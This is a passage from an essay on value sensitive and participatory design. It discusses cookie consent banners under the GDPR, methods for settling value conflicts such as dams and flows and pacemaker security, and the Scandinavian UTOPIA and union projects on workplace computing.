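European law later required that cooperation. Under the EU's rules on electronic privacy and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), websites must get consent for most cookies they don't strictly need to function. They responded with the consent banners that nearly every visitor in Europe now sees. Lawmakers started from the same value as Friedman's team, although VSD did not cause the banners, and translated it into requirements for millions of sites, whose owners often earn more when visitors consent.

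In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues collected the consent banners that 680 popular British websites had bought from the five leading suppliers. They checked the banners against three minimal conditions drawn from European law: visitors had to consent by an explicit action, refusing everything had to be as easy as accepting everything, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Compliance may have improved since then, but the conditions were lenient. None of them required visitors to understand the banner, so a banner that nobody read could pass.

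Nouwens and colleagues then tested how layout affected consent in an experiment with 40 people. Taking the "reject all" button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but Utz and colleagues had also found that designs that nudged people towards accepting had a large effect. Their paper, *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), reports field experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website.

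A swing of more than 20 points after moving a button suggests that many of the recorded choices reflect the button's position, or a wish to get to the page, rather than what people wanted. People who object to tracking would object to it in either layout. The site still has a valid-looking record that the visitor agreed.

*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) offers a general explanation. Engineers model norms as conditions that a system either fulfils or doesn't, while conduct can promote a value to any degree, or not at all. A system can therefore fulfil every norm and do very little for the value the norms were meant to promote. With cookies, this gap appears mostly in comprehension and distraction. A regulator can check for a button by looking at the site, but has to study people to find out whether they understood. Site owners also have a motive to look for designs that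 pass the check and still get the clicks they want.

Friedman's team described this failure years before banners became common. That counts in favour of its model of consent, since anyone applying the sixth criterion in advance would have expected people to click by rote. But the Mozilla tools might not have worked any better on a hundred sites a day. People who wanted to refuse cookies also had to do so one by one with those tools, and most people would probably have ignored the sidebar.

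One remedy is to test for the value as well as the requirement. A regulator could ask a sample of visitors, a minute after they click, what they agreed to and whether they meant to, and fail a banner if too many did not know. This test would cost more than checking for a button and would need an agreed pass mark, but it would be much harder to pass with clever layout.

The European Commission proposed a different remedy in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have required websites to obey a machine-readable signal from the browser, so that people could state their choice once instead of on every site. Friedman's team had also worked on the browser 25 years earlier, but had no power to impose a duty on websites.

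*Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, moved to delete the article after intensive lobbying. Nineteen digital-rights groups asked for its return in September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*), but the Council left it out of the negotiating position it agreed on 21 October. Under that position, most cookies would still need consent, but six purposes would be exempt, including measuring advertisements matched only to the page a person is reading (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). After a refusal, a site could not repeat its request for four months.

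These changes are still proposals. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, the European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate with the Council. The Council's version would interrupt users less often, which would help somewhat with distraction. It would do little for comprehension, because the remaining banners would still come from sites that profit when users consent.

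### Would two teams build the same thing?

Two competent teams designing a health app could both put privacy at the top of the hierarchy and still build different apps. *Design for values*, a handbook chapter (Van de Poel, 2024), describes three common conceptions of privacy and the designs they lead to. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously where it can, and delete it after a time. If privacy is control, the app may collect a good deal of data, but it needs screens where users decide who sees what, and a database that records those decisions and lets users revise them. If privacy is Helen Nissenbaum's "contextual integrity", information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from, so a patient's records may go to her doctor but not to her employer. The team has to establish those norms beforehand and build them into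 the app.

A system can pass every test its own team wrote and still fail to protect a value as someone else understands it. Nissenbaum gives the example of a hospital records system, quoted by the Delft Design for Values Institute. The designers protect privacy by letting each member of staff open only certain fields. A critic who thinks of privacy as control would give access only to the patient, unless the patient decided otherwise. More careful testing would not settle the disagreement, because the two sides would be testing for different things.

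Trust has also been defined in different ways. Friedman, Kahn and Borning say that people trust when they are vulnerable to harm from others but believe those others would not harm them. The American report *Trust in Cyberspace* called a system trustworthy if it performed as expected in matters such as security and reliability. A team using the report's definition would count crashes and break-ins. A team using the first definition would find out whether customers can judge the goodwill of the people they are dealing with, and a fraudulent shop would fail even if its servers were excellent. Friedman, Kahn and Borning recommend careful working definitions partly so that teams can compare results. Such definitions make it obvious when two teams have studied different things, but they don't give either team a reason to switch.

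Different people using the value hierarchy get different results at its upper levels, but much more similar results lower down. Two manufacturers given the figure of 450 cm² will build cages with the same floor area, and two browser makers given the rule "refuse third-party cookies by default" will ship the same default. They agree because someone, such as a legislature, a standards body or a client, fixed the requirement, not because of the method. An engineer can reuse the requirement without repeating the ethical argument, but also inherits any mistake in it, as the makers of hen cages did.

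The hierarchy is most useful for finding out what people disagree about. Van de Poel suggested in his Delft lecture that a team could draw a separate hierarchy for each group of stakeholders and look for the level where the hierarchies differ. If a farmer and an animal-welfare campaigner both want hens to behave naturally but disagree about how much floor area this takes, ethologists can study how much space hens need. If the farmer thinks good health is enough for a hen's welfare and the campaigner doesn't, measuring floor space won't resolve their disagreement, and they will have to argue about what welfare means.

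## Settling conflicts between values

Even when everyone agrees on what each value requires, the requirements may conflict. A password on a wireless pacemaker keeps strangers from changing its settings, but also shuts out an emergency doctor who doesn't know it. *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (Denning, Borning and colleagues, 2010) describes this as a tension between security and safety.

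Friedman and Hendry advise designers to treat most tensions between values as constraints on the design rather than as either/or choices. They have had little success asking people to balance two values in the abstract, for example by setting a slider between reputation and trust. They get more useful answers by asking how a particular feature affects a particular value. Value dams and flows, VSD's method for settling tensions, uses answers like these.

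### Value dams and flows

In 2007 Jessica Miller and colleagues reported on CodeCOOP, a groupware system with which employees of a large software company could share code and knowledge. Such a system is useful only if people ask questions, but a silly question can damage the asker's reputation. Anonymity would protect the asker, but colleagues may not trust an anonymous reply. The team handled these tensions roughly as follows:

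1. List the possible features of the system, along with possible company policies on its use.
2. Survey the stakeholders about each one. A typical item asks people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agree that they would be less inclined to trust an anonymous reply.
3. Remove every option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose. These options are the dams.
4. Give prominence to those remaining options that many stakeholders like. These are the flows.

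Friedman and colleagues report that projects have set the threshold for a dam at around 7–10%, and they call the right figure an open research question. They describe the threshold for a flow only as "a good percentage" of stakeholders.

Miller's team used the results to choose CodeCOOP's features and refine the policy on its use. The team also designed the features together with performance incentives from management. In Friedman and Hendry's book, Janet Davis contrasts CodeCOOP, which was deployed successfully, with BlueReach, another system for sharing knowledge at work. BlueReach's designers had seen reputation mainly as a reason for people to share what they knew. Researchers found only after a disappointing launch that fear for their reputations had stopped people from using it.

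The comparison is a good reason to ask about harms before building anything, but it provides little evidence about dams and flows in particular. Ordinary interviews might have revealed the same fear, and CodeCOOP's incentives could account for some of its success.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a team surveys 200 employees about five features of a similar system. The figures below are invented. A feature counts as a flow if it is not a dam and at least half the employees favour it.

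| Feature | Strongly oppose | Favour | Dam at 7% | Dam at 10% | Dam at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search across all teams' questions | 1% | 82% | Flow | Flow | Flow |
| Email alert when a reply arrives | 3% | 45% | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Anonymous questions | 8% | 64% | Removed | Flow | Flow |
| Public ranking of the best answerers | 12% | 58% | Removed | Removed | Flow |
| Weekly report to managers on who asked what | 31% | 22% | Removed | Removed | Removed |

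With a threshold of 7%, employees have to ask questions under their own names, while with 10% they can ask anonymously. Projects have used thresholds in a range that includes both, so two teams could follow the method faithfully with the same survey and build different systems. At 15%, the company also gets a public ranking, despite strong objections from 24 people.

Whom the team surveys matters just as much. Sixteen of the 200 people surveyed strongly oppose anonymous questions. If the team also surveys 100 sales staff who don't object, those 16 fall from 8% to about 5% of the total, and the team keeps the feature even with a 7% cutoff. But if all 16 work in a support team of 40 that has to answer the questions, 40% of the people most affected strongly oppose the feature.

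A low threshold protects minorities that a majority vote would override. This makes sense when people object strongly because of serious harm and others approve only for convenience, but the method gives the same protection to any minority. For example, sixteen managers who dislike awkward questions could block a feature that 128 of their colleagues want.

Removing a feature can also create a new objection. Without anonymous questions, everyone would have to ask by name, and more than 16 people might strongly oppose that. A careful survey would therefore list "questions under real names" as a separate option. If both options were dams, the team would have to look for a third, such as showing the asker's name only to a moderator.

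### When no single design suits everyone

Denning and colleagues showed 13 patients with heart implants mock-ups of eight security systems, including a password engraved on a medical-alert bracelet, a password tattooed as a barcode, and several electronic wristbands. People at computer-security conferences had often suggested the tattoo because a patient can't lose it. The researchers worried that it would recall the tattooing of concentration-camp prisoners, but included it to find out what patients thought. Patients did raise concerns about unwanted historical associations and self-image, and the researchers concluded that patients found some technically workable systems undesirable.

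Each of the 13 patients made up nearly 8% of the sample, so at a threshold of 7% any one of them could rule out a system. The researchers extended the method to choose a set of systems instead of one. According to Friedman and Hendry, the team started with the system that was least offensive to the largest number of patients. It then added the system most popular among patients who hadn't said they liked the first, and continued until every patient had at least one system they liked.

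This works where people can use different versions of a product side by side, but Denning and colleagues discuss how having several versions complicates usability, regulation and expense. For example, an ambulance crew would have to work out which system an unconscious patient had. Some decisions also allow only one version, since a town can't both build a motorway and leave the land as it was.

### Can values be compared?

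The dams and flows method counts objections and approvals without determining how much security is worth a given loss of safety. Ibo van de Poel distinguishes several other approaches, some of which require that judgment. The pacemaker can illustrate all of them.

Cost-benefit analysis means putting a price on every effect and picking the option with the largest net benefit. The team would need a price for a death caused by a delay in reaching the implant's settings, and another for a stranger reading the patient's heart records. The method assumes that money can measure all the values involved, and that enough of one value can make up for any loss of another.

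Multi-criteria comparison uses scores and weights instead of prices. Suppose a team scores an unprotected implant 1 out of 5 for security and 5 for emergency access, and a password bracelet 4 and 3. With equal weights, the bracelet wins by 3.5 to 3. If emergency access counts three times as much as security, the unprotected implant wins by 4 to 3.25. The method still assumes a fixed rate of exchange between the two values, and in this example the result depends on that rate.

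A team that doubts there is such a rate can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all. Extra security then can't make up for locking doctors out. But this doesn't help the team choose between two designs that both pass, or decide what to do if none does. The minimums may also hide a trade-off, as the figure of 450 cm² per hen probably did.

Reasoning about the values means asking why each one matters in this case and which has the stronger claim. Denning and colleagues thought the risk of an attack on the implants of the time was low, so a team might put emergency access ahead of security for now. This approach doesn't require a common unit, but it assumes that people can tell which of two reasons is stronger without one, and two sensible teams may still disagree.

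A team can also respecify a value by reconsidering what it requires. Denning and colleagues did not require protection against someone with prolonged physical control over the patient, because such a person could do harm in other ways and the patient would probably notice. That narrower idea of security is easier to combine with emergency access. But a team could keep narrowing a value until it fits whatever the team wanted to build.

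Technical innovation means finding a new design that serves both values. One of the wristbands in the study makes the implant respond only to authorised equipment while the patient wears it. If somebody removes the wristband or an accident destroys it, any hospital's equipment can communicate with the implant. This greatly reduces the conflict between security and safety, but the patient has to wear a wristband every day, which affects appearance, convenience and self-image.

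Alexei Czeskis and colleagues, who wrote the PhoneTracker story, found a similar way to ease the tension between a teenager's privacy and safety. After interviewing nine teenagers and their parents, they concluded that a phone should strongly protect information about a teenager's activities in ordinary situations but release it immediately in an emergency. Agreement was easier because the families were volunteers who presumably got on reasonably well. When they disagreed, the teenagers were usually willing to share more than their parents wanted them to.

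A team should probably try respecification and innovation first, because neither requires anyone to rank the values. Any remaining conflict needs one of the other methods, or a decision by someone with the authority to make it.

### UrbanSim

The designers of UrbanSim, a land-use and transport simulation, mostly left it to others to decide which values should take priority. Officials and residents use its forecasts to debate plans for their region, and they disagree politically about what makes a good place to live. If the software had ranked plans by its designers' own weighting of values, anyone who rejected that weighting would have had good reason to ignore it.

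Friedman and colleagues explain that the team therefore built in fairness, accountability and support for the democratic process. It left to users the values on which they might differ, such as environmental sustainability, opportunities for business expansion and walkable neighbourhoods.

Users express these values through indicators, which are measures calculated from the simulation's results, such as the amount of farmland lost to building or the time people spend travelling to work. A group can choose the indicators that matter to it and explain why. Each indicator also has a separate technical description of what it measures. An environmental organisation might point to the farmland lost under a plan, and an association of estate agents to the number of new homes. Because both would be using the same simulation of the same plan, they could argue about which result matters more without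 first arguing about whose forecast to believe.

For this to work, programmers must be able to add a measure when a group asks for one. According to Friedman and Hendry, UrbanSim's programmers designed its architecture so that they could easily add new indicators and models. Davis also built a prototype that let residents explore how a regional policy would affect their own households.

This is a better division of labour than asking designers to settle a region's political disputes, but it isn't neutral. A group can't get an indicator for something the simulation doesn't represent. If the simulation doesn't track which tenants have to move when rents rise, for example, the groups speaking for those tenants will have less evidence to bring to the debate. The built-in values are also open to dispute. Someone who thinks landowners should be free to build whatever they like may not accept that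 the public should debate the matter at all.

### Choosing within a budget

Unlike UrbanSim, which informs a debate, participatory value evaluation collects people's decisions. Niek Mouter and colleagues in the Netherlands developed it as an alternative to conventional cost-benefit analysis. Each participant sees a set of options with their costs and expected effects, and chooses a package that fits a fixed budget.

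Suppose a town has €10 million to spend. A bus lane costs €6 million, a cycle path €4 million and a flood wall €7 million. A resident can choose the bus lane and the cycle path together, but anyone who wants the flood wall has to give up both. In a survey that asked only which projects people liked, a resident could approve all three. Analysts can use the choices many people make within the budget to estimate how much weight they give to effects such as shorter journeys or fewer floods.

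The limit can be something other than money. When about 30,000 people in the Netherlands used the method in 2020 to advise on relaxing the country's first coronavirus lockdown, the limit was the extra pressure hospitals could take.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues have also used the method in VSD, to rank people's value preferences. Cociancig and Heuer single out their project as a rare case of AI work that uses an explicit method for tensions between values.

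Participatory value evaluation still assumes that values can be compared, but participants make the comparison themselves, using concrete options whose costs they can see. This makes it more informative than a survey of likes and dislikes, but it protects minorities less than dams and flows does. If most residents prefer the bus lane and the cycle path, the few whose houses flood will lose. Under dams and flows, their strong objection to a plan without a wall might have been enough to block it.

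### Who sets the numbers?

The main objection to all these methods is that the designers' own values still affect the result through the settings they choose. A team that chooses 7% instead of 10% decides whether employees can ask questions anonymously, and a team that triples the weight on emergency access decides to leave the pacemaker unprotected. In participatory value evaluation, whoever sets the budget and draws up the options rules out many results before anyone takes part. Survey figures can make such decisions look like the stakeholders' own.

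Researchers in VSD accept much of this. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) lists value tensions among the field's big unsolved problems. It also includes a statement by five researchers that VSD had not directly addressed power, and that in social research generally, researchers decide which stakeholders are heard, in what order and how.

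The best reply is that no method can avoid such choices, and a number at least lets other people see and test them. A designer who decides by intuition also gives some objections more weight than others, but nobody can check how much. A team can fix its threshold before seeing the answers, publish it, and show what it would have built with a different one. In the invented survey, the search function passes at all three thresholds and the report to managers fails at all three, so the choice of threshold affects only anonymous questions and the public ranking.

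This reply seems right but incomplete. The designer's influence becomes visible and often smaller, but somebody still has to decide about the two disputed features. The employees could vote on them, or on the threshold itself, but then somebody has to choose the voting rule and decide who gets a vote. The same is true when software votes on people's behalf, using preferences it has learned from them. A union or a town council already has rules for this that its members or residents mostly accept. A design team inside a company usually has only the authority that management gives it, and managers who want the weekly report can order it regardless of the survey results.

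## Designing together with the people who will use the system

In a dams-and-flows survey, employees rate features that designers have already thought of. Participatory design lets them work on the design before it is settled, often with paper, cardboard and other cheap materials. Several of its techniques come from UTOPIA, a project in which Nordic graphic workers and researchers designed computer tools for laying out newspaper pages.

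### The UTOPIA laboratory

By 1980 the earlier Scandinavian projects had helped unions win agreements on how employers introduced computers. But Ehn recalls that unions had only limited influence over training and the organisation of work, partly because the available machines left few alternatives. UTOPIA's research programme, quoted by Lundin, therefore proposed a "yet untried offensive strategy" in which unions would develop alternative technology themselves. Graphic workers had good reason to try this, because computers had already cost many of them their jobs, and the whole occupation was in danger in Britain and the United States.

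The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union initiated the project in 1981. Its name is a Scandinavian acronym for training, technology and products from a quality-of-work perspective. About fifteen people took part. *Co-operative Design*, a retrospective published in 2000 by Bødker, Ehn and two other project members, lists five union members among the participants, four in Stockholm and one in Aarhus. The researchers came from the Swedish Centre for Working Life, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and Aarhus University. Swedish state bodies provided most of the money.

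At the time, making up a page meant cutting out text, headlines and pictures with a knife and arranging them on a page-sized sheet. The researchers first studied this work in the conventional way, by interviewing graphic workers and turning the answers into written descriptions and diagrams of information flows. Ehn reports that this went badly because the workers and researchers could hardly use these documents to discuss a future system. They then changed their approach, visiting printing plants, trade shows and suppliers together, spending much more time teaching each other their trades, and starting to simulate the work in a laboratory.

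The laboratory had wooden mice, paper menus and sequences of colour slides that imitated the steps of a task on a screen. A typographer could lay out a page at a mock workstation and tell the designers that the screen should be big enough to show two facing pages. He could also show them what he meant by cropping a picture, and find that one version of the tool let him produce a well-balanced page while another didn't.

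One mock-up was an empty cardboard box labelled "desktop laser printer". In 1982 such printers existed only in advanced research laboratories, and the typographers had never heard of them. But the box reminded them of the proof machine they had used with lead type, so they could imagine how a cheap printer would fit into their work. They could not have asked for this printer in an interview. Ehn thinks the designers were responsible for knowing about such possibilities and presenting them in a form the workers could try.

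In 1983 the project published requirement specifications, which set out what workers should demand when an employer introduced new technology or reorganised the work. Lundin reports that unions used them in collective bargaining and local negotiations. The project had struggled with written descriptions earlier, but by now the workers had tried the tasks on simulated equipment and knew what they wanted, and union negotiators need demands in writing.

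Ehn's account is good evidence that the first approach failed, since he had helped choose it. It is weaker evidence for mock-ups in particular, because the joint visits and the extra time might have helped almost as much without them, and nobody tried that.

### Skill that people can't put into words

Ehn uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy to explain why the written descriptions failed. Wittgenstein compared knowing how high Mont Blanc is with knowing how a clarinet sounds. Anyone who knows the height can state it, but people who recognise the sound immediately still can't describe it adequately to someone who has never heard a clarinet.

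In interviews, the typographers gave answers of the Mont Blanc kind. They could name their tools and say that the text goes on the page before the headline. They couldn't explain how to handle the knife or what makes a layout good, except by doing the work or pointing to good and bad pages. Ehn's argument for mock-ups is roughly this:

1. Skilled work depends partly on knowledge that workers can use but can't state.
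2. A specification contains only what somebody has managed to state.
3. A tool built from a specification alone may therefore fail to support part of the work.
4. Workers can use their unstated knowledge when they try out a tool, and can tell whether it helps or gets in the way.
5. Designers should therefore let them try a simulated tool before building the real one.

Ehn also takes from Wittgenstein the idea that what a picture describes depends on how people use it. An accurate diagram of information flows may mean little to a typographer who has never worked with one, while an empty box can mean a lot if it resembles a machine he knows. In *Setting the Stage for Design as Action*, Ehn (1992) adds that users and designers need not understand an exercise in the same way, as long as it makes sense to both. A typographer may see a session as laying out a page, while an engineer sees it as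 testing screen size.

The argument is convincing as a case that workers can recognise a bad tool when they try one, but it doesn't show that a mock-up transfers their skill to the designers. Somebody still has to turn "this page looks wrong" into instructions for a computer, and some of what the typographer knows may get lost. Ehn accepts that written descriptions remain useful in design but objects to treating them as a complete picture of the work.

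He also concedes that relying on existing skills may hinder revolutionary designs, although he thinks these are rare. A typographer can judge whether a new tool is as good as a knife and paste, but may be less help with desktop publishing, whose users could include office workers who have never laid out a page. Someone therefore has to decide whose skills the design should start from.

Where people meet can also affect how far their ideas depart from current practice. *Participatory Design*, Muller's survey of the field's methods, describes a study of telephone operators' work in which meetings in the operators' offices stayed close to actual practice, while those in the research offices tended to produce more innovative ideas. A team that wants both could alternate between the two.

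### The techniques and how they fail

Even people with plenty of relevant skill may not enjoy design meetings. Ehn reports that most users in the Scandinavian projects found design work boring, and some stopped coming. He cites three conditions for successful participation from the management theorist Russell Ackoff: it must make a difference to the participants, somebody must be likely to carry out the results, and it must be fun. PD researchers adopted workshops and games partly to make participation fun.

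A **future workshop** is useful at the start of a project, when people have not yet agreed on the problem. The format comes from civic planning in Germany. Nurses, a ward manager and two designers, for example, might meet in a room away from the ward, with large sheets of paper and pens, and work through three stages:

1. Criticise the present, by listing what is wrong with the way the ward passes on information between shifts.
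2. Imagine a better future, without yet worrying about cost or technology.
3. Plan how to get there, by choosing ideas that the ward could carry out and deciding who will do what.

Participants leave the workshop with a shared list of problems and a plan, but the plan may never be carried out if the hospital gives nobody the time, money or authority to do it. A well-run workshop can meet Ackoff's condition that participation be fun, but it needs outside support to meet his other two.

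**Work organisation games** deal with who does what, which a new computer system can easily change. UTOPIA had a box of waxed cards for modelling how work was divided. In some games of this kind, workers and designers arrange cards representing parts of the work on a poster and add notes. In others, they take turns drawing a card that describes a situation at work and leading a discussion of it. At the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, the board was a map of the factory and the pieces were coloured bits of foam. Players gave the pieces meanings as they planned where new technology should go. Muller quotes the organisers' observation that, early in the game, the group often accepted a piece's position only once almost everybody had touched it. Players also had to justify where they put things, and they finished with a proposed layout and the reasons for it.

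Because a game is nobody's normal job, a manager has less of an advantage over a machine operator, but the manager is still in charge after the game. Bødker and colleagues admit to a related mistake in a later project with the Danish labour inspection service, where they sometimes worked with a group without paying much attention to its members' relationships in the organisation. They conclude that a friendly atmosphere can easily seduce everyone "until the real power issues show up".

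**Mock-ups** are useful once there is a tool to try. Users carry out a familiar task with a dummy made of cardboard, wood or paper, while designers watch, ask questions and change it. The session produces a revised dummy and clearer requirements. According to TISDD's *Cardboard Prototyping*, a guide for service designers, cheap materials help because people feel more comfortable suggesting changes to something its makers clearly intend to throw away. Brandt (2007), in *How tangible mock-ups support design collaboration*, found that a very detailed mock-up led to a more focused conversation than a rough one but raised a smaller range of issues. A team that builds a polished model too early may therefore get many comments about the buttons but few about whether anyone needs the device. Mock-ups can also mislead people about what is feasible. Because a cardboard computer never crashes or responds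 slowly, a group may settle on a design that nobody can build at a reasonable price.

**PICTIVE** applies the same idea to computer screens. *Designing a Groupware Implementation of a Manual Participatory Design Process* (Muller, Smith and colleagues, 1992) describes how users, developers, marketing staff and human factors specialists build an interface together on a shared surface. They use coloured paper, sticky notes, markers, scissors, and pre-printed icons and window borders. A camera records the session, which usually ends with a walkthrough of the finished design that serves as the minutes. Developers can then work from the recording and the paper design. The materials are deliberately simple because nearly everyone can use scissors equally well, whereas prototyping software gives programmers an advantage.

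Equally skilled people can still produce different designs. In an early PICTIVE session, eight users working to improve a printed report split into two groups, and their conflicting designs nearly derailed the session. The organisers have since limited how much people work separately. Sessions in different regions can still produce different designs, and Muller and colleagues ask how to reconcile them, and how a team can know when to stop if every new session improves on the last. An outsider could easily run PICTIVE from a written description, but these problems suggest that two teams would often produce different screens.

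The designers of TelePICTIVE tried to let people in different places design together by adapting PICTIVE, a paper-based method, for networked computers. The new version also recorded every change. They worried that it might give skilled computer users an advantage that paper had removed. They had used PICTIVE to design it, but everyone on the design team was computer literate, so they had not yet tested it with the people most likely to struggle.

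**Cooperative prototyping** uses working software. A user tries a task, the designer changes the program during the session where possible, and the user tries again. This reveals practical limits that cardboard mock-ups don't show, and the group ends up with a program that a user has already tried on a realistic task. But Muller reports time-consuming breakdowns when a new idea needed a lot of programming. A team can avoid some of this waiting by giving people a series of partial versions to use in their jobs, although those people then depend on unfinished software. One project did this with a database for a non-profit organisation's funding work.

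### How the techniques spread

Kuhn and Winograd (1996) wrote in *Participatory Design* that large software companies were starting to accept that they should design with users. Four years later, Bødker and colleagues described early user involvement with simple prototypes as a standard to which most developers paid "at least lip service". They blamed the gap between this standard and practice mostly on a lack of time and understanding.

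The techniques also spread beyond adults at work. In the KidStory project, which began in 1998, schoolchildren in Sweden and England helped design computer tools for telling stories together. One team of four children and two adults made a mock-up of a storytelling machine. Teachers of interface design have adopted the cheap materials too. In a handout, the French research group ExSitu tells designers to simulate interactive systems with coloured paper, sticky notes, foam and cardboard.

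Contextual inquiry, the fieldwork part of Beyer and Holtzblatt's contextual design, is one of two better-defined methods that carried these ideas into ordinary software projects. The designer watches the worker do the job and checks her interpretation with him as she watches. This helps uncover unstated skills, because the worker can show the designer things he would not have thought to mention in a meeting.

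MUST, a method that the Danish researchers Finn Kensing, Jesper Simonsen and Keld Bødker published in 1998, covers the early part of an IT project, when an organisation is still working out what it needs. It combines observation of the work with workshops for staff and managers. Muller lists several exercises from the three researchers' later textbook, including drawing timelines, writing the history of a business process and mapping who communicates with whom. The exercises use plain diagrams because the staff and the people who later receive the results usually don't know technical notation.

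These methods can give users very different amounts of influence. In 1994 Tom Erickson of Apple suggested measuring participation by how directly users deal with the designers, how long they stay involved, how much of the system they help to shape, and how much control they have over decisions. Kuhn and Winograd place the original Scandinavian projects near the top on all four measures. Contextual inquiry can be just as direct, but the designer may then make every decision without the worker.

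### Better tools or more power?

Several PD researchers think the field gave up too much control as its techniques spread. Gregory (2003), in *Scandinavian Approaches to Participatory Design*, reports Bjerknes and Bratteteig's objection that focusing closely on the design session separates it from the wider organisation, where people exercise power. They also deny that a democratic design process always leads to a democratic result. Morten Kyng, a member of UTOPIA, observed in the late 1990s that the strategy of combining independent union work with bargaining had almost disappeared. Bødker and colleagues largely accept this description, writing that "We have become more of designers than of politicians".

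Their defenders can reply that better tools for skilled work were always part of the aim. UTOPIA had the quality of work in its name, and Lundin lists job skills, the quality of work and the quality of products among the values the project tried to build into hardware and software. Iversen, Kanstrup and Petersen want to revive the founding ideals for technology in everyday life, and they name quality as one of those ideals, alongside democracy and emancipation. A typographer who keeps his craft and gets a tool that suits it has gained something important, even if he has no more say over how the newspaper is run.

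This reply is historically correct, but it leaves out the condition that workers control production. *A Tool Perspective on Design of Interactive Computer Support for Skilled Workers*, an early statement of UTOPIA's approach, calls for tools to be used "with skill by workers in control of the production". Ehn likewise writes that participation in design is not enough to make work democratic, and that local unions must play an active part.

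Developments in Sweden complicate the criticism. Bødker and colleagues recall that in the early 1980s, when the unions were very strong, laws and agreements improved but work itself did not become much more rewarding. By 2000 the unions were weaker, but production had changed in the direction they had wanted, with strong support from top management. Workers can evidently benefit without much formal power if managers come to see their skills as an asset.

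But managers can later withdraw such benefits, and the techniques don't prevent this. An employer could run the same mock-up session to find out which parts of a typographer's job the software could take over. The typographers in UTOPIA had some protection because their union had helped start the project and could use the results in negotiations.

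## Winning a say over how the system is used

UTOPIA's graphic workers could take their specifications into negotiations because Scandinavian unions had spent the 1970s learning to bargain about computers. Ehn, drawing on the Swedish researcher Åke Sandberg, explains why the unions found this harder than bargaining about pay. Union negotiators had clear demands about wages and hours, often in figures, and could settle them in a short round of talks. With a new computer system, they had only vague aims and lacked some of the technical knowledge they needed, and the design work could go on for years without an obvious moment to negotiate.

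### The procedure

Researchers and unions developed the collective resource approach to close this gap. Kraft and Bansler (1992), in *The Collective Resource Approach*, describe a model for local unions that amounts to roughly these steps:

1. The local union sets up a study group of its own members, separate from any project group that management runs.
2. The group brings in outside help, such as researchers, consultants or national officials who have dealt with new technology before.
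3. It investigates the planned system and its likely effects on jobs and working conditions, and looks for alternatives.
4. It discusses the results with the other members, so that the negotiators have support behind them.
5. The union takes a counter-proposal to management and bargains for a local agreement.

National unions support this work by negotiating framework agreements with the employers' federations, paying for courses and sponsoring research.

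The separate group is unusual. Many employers were happy to put workers on a project team, but Kraft and Bansler explain that these workers were often not union representatives, and that those who were could end up as "hostages" with no real influence. A lone repair worker among engineers has to react to their proposals, but if he also belongs to a union group that has studied the same system, he can bring his own. Ehn considers this parallel, independent learning the most important condition for a union's participation in design.

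### Norway's data agreements

According to Ehn, the original plan for the Norwegian metalworkers' project was for two researchers and two members of the national union's staff to study some computer systems, survey the union's goals and draw up demands, while the branches at four workplaces acted as reference groups. But the union members couldn't apply the findings to their daily work. The team had copied its plan from research for managers, who, unlike the union, already had clear goals and decades of discussion about how to use such results.

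The team therefore reversed the roles, so that the branches chose problems from their own workplaces and the researchers assisted them. Groups of members met at least twice a week for two to three hours and did a lot of homework between meetings. One group evaluated its company's computer-based planning systems, including one still under development. Other groups looked at workers' experience of helping to plan a new plant, proposed a reorganisation of a main assembly line, or drafted a policy programme for their branch.

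*Participatory Design that Matters* (Bødker and Kyng, 2018) lists problems that came to light at one of the factories. A new production planning system would inevitably have led to more overtime. Workers could enter data at its shop-floor terminals but not look anything up, and they could not program the new numerically controlled machines there. A negotiator who knew only that "a computer" was coming could not have raised these problems.

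The best-known result was the data agreements, which regulated how employers introduced computer systems. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1995), in *User Participation and Democracy*, date the first one to 1973, at the firm Viking Askim, while Ehn dates it to the beginning of 1974. In April 1975 the national federations of unions and employers signed a central agreement. It required management to inform employees through their shop stewards, in language that non-specialists could understand and early enough for them to comment before a decision took effect. It also gave employees' representatives access to all documentation on the hardware and software it covered. Many local agreements followed, and workplaces elected "data shop stewards", a union role that the central agreement had created.

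This was a success by the project's own standard, which counted union action as the result, and the agreements spread well beyond the four workplaces. But the passages Ehn quotes gave unions a right to be informed and heard, not to decide. People also had to understand the documents to use that right, so training mattered. Bødker (1996), in *Creating Conditions for Participation*, reports that the Danish DUE project offered a one-week course for up to 500 union members a year for about 13 years. Participants spent much of the course planning immediate action for their local unions.

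### The repair shop at Örebro

The Swedish project DEMOS worked with unions at a newspaper, a metal factory, a department store and a locomotive repair shop in Örebro. Ehn describes the repair shop in most detail. In 1974 the state railway told the union that it would introduce a planning system called ISA-KLAR. The union had recently succeeded in getting piecework abolished at the shop, and management hoped the system would help it redesign the workplace and issue work orders automatically.

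Management's project groups, each with at least one union representative, interviewed repair workers about how they did their jobs. ISA-KLAR then split each job into tiny timed steps. A worker might receive instructions to fetch two tools, go to the carriage, crawl into position and remove a cotter pin.

After two years of this, the union was unhappy with its lack of influence and information. In March 1976 it set up its own group of 14 people and asked the DEMOS researchers to check the timings. They agreed that the timings mattered much less than the danger that the system would take the skill out of the work, and the group then investigated how the whole shop planned its production. It reported that workers wasted a lot of time looking for tools and spare parts, and that fixed monthly wages had improved solidarity and the quality of repairs.

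Union representatives raised these problems in management's project groups too, but their chances of influencing the design there were, in Ehn's words, "more or less illusory". The consultants went on developing ISA-KLAR, and how the shop should plan its work never got onto the agenda. The union's own group concluded that the system had to stop until the two sides had agreed on rules for its design and use. The local union adopted this position and got the central union to support it.

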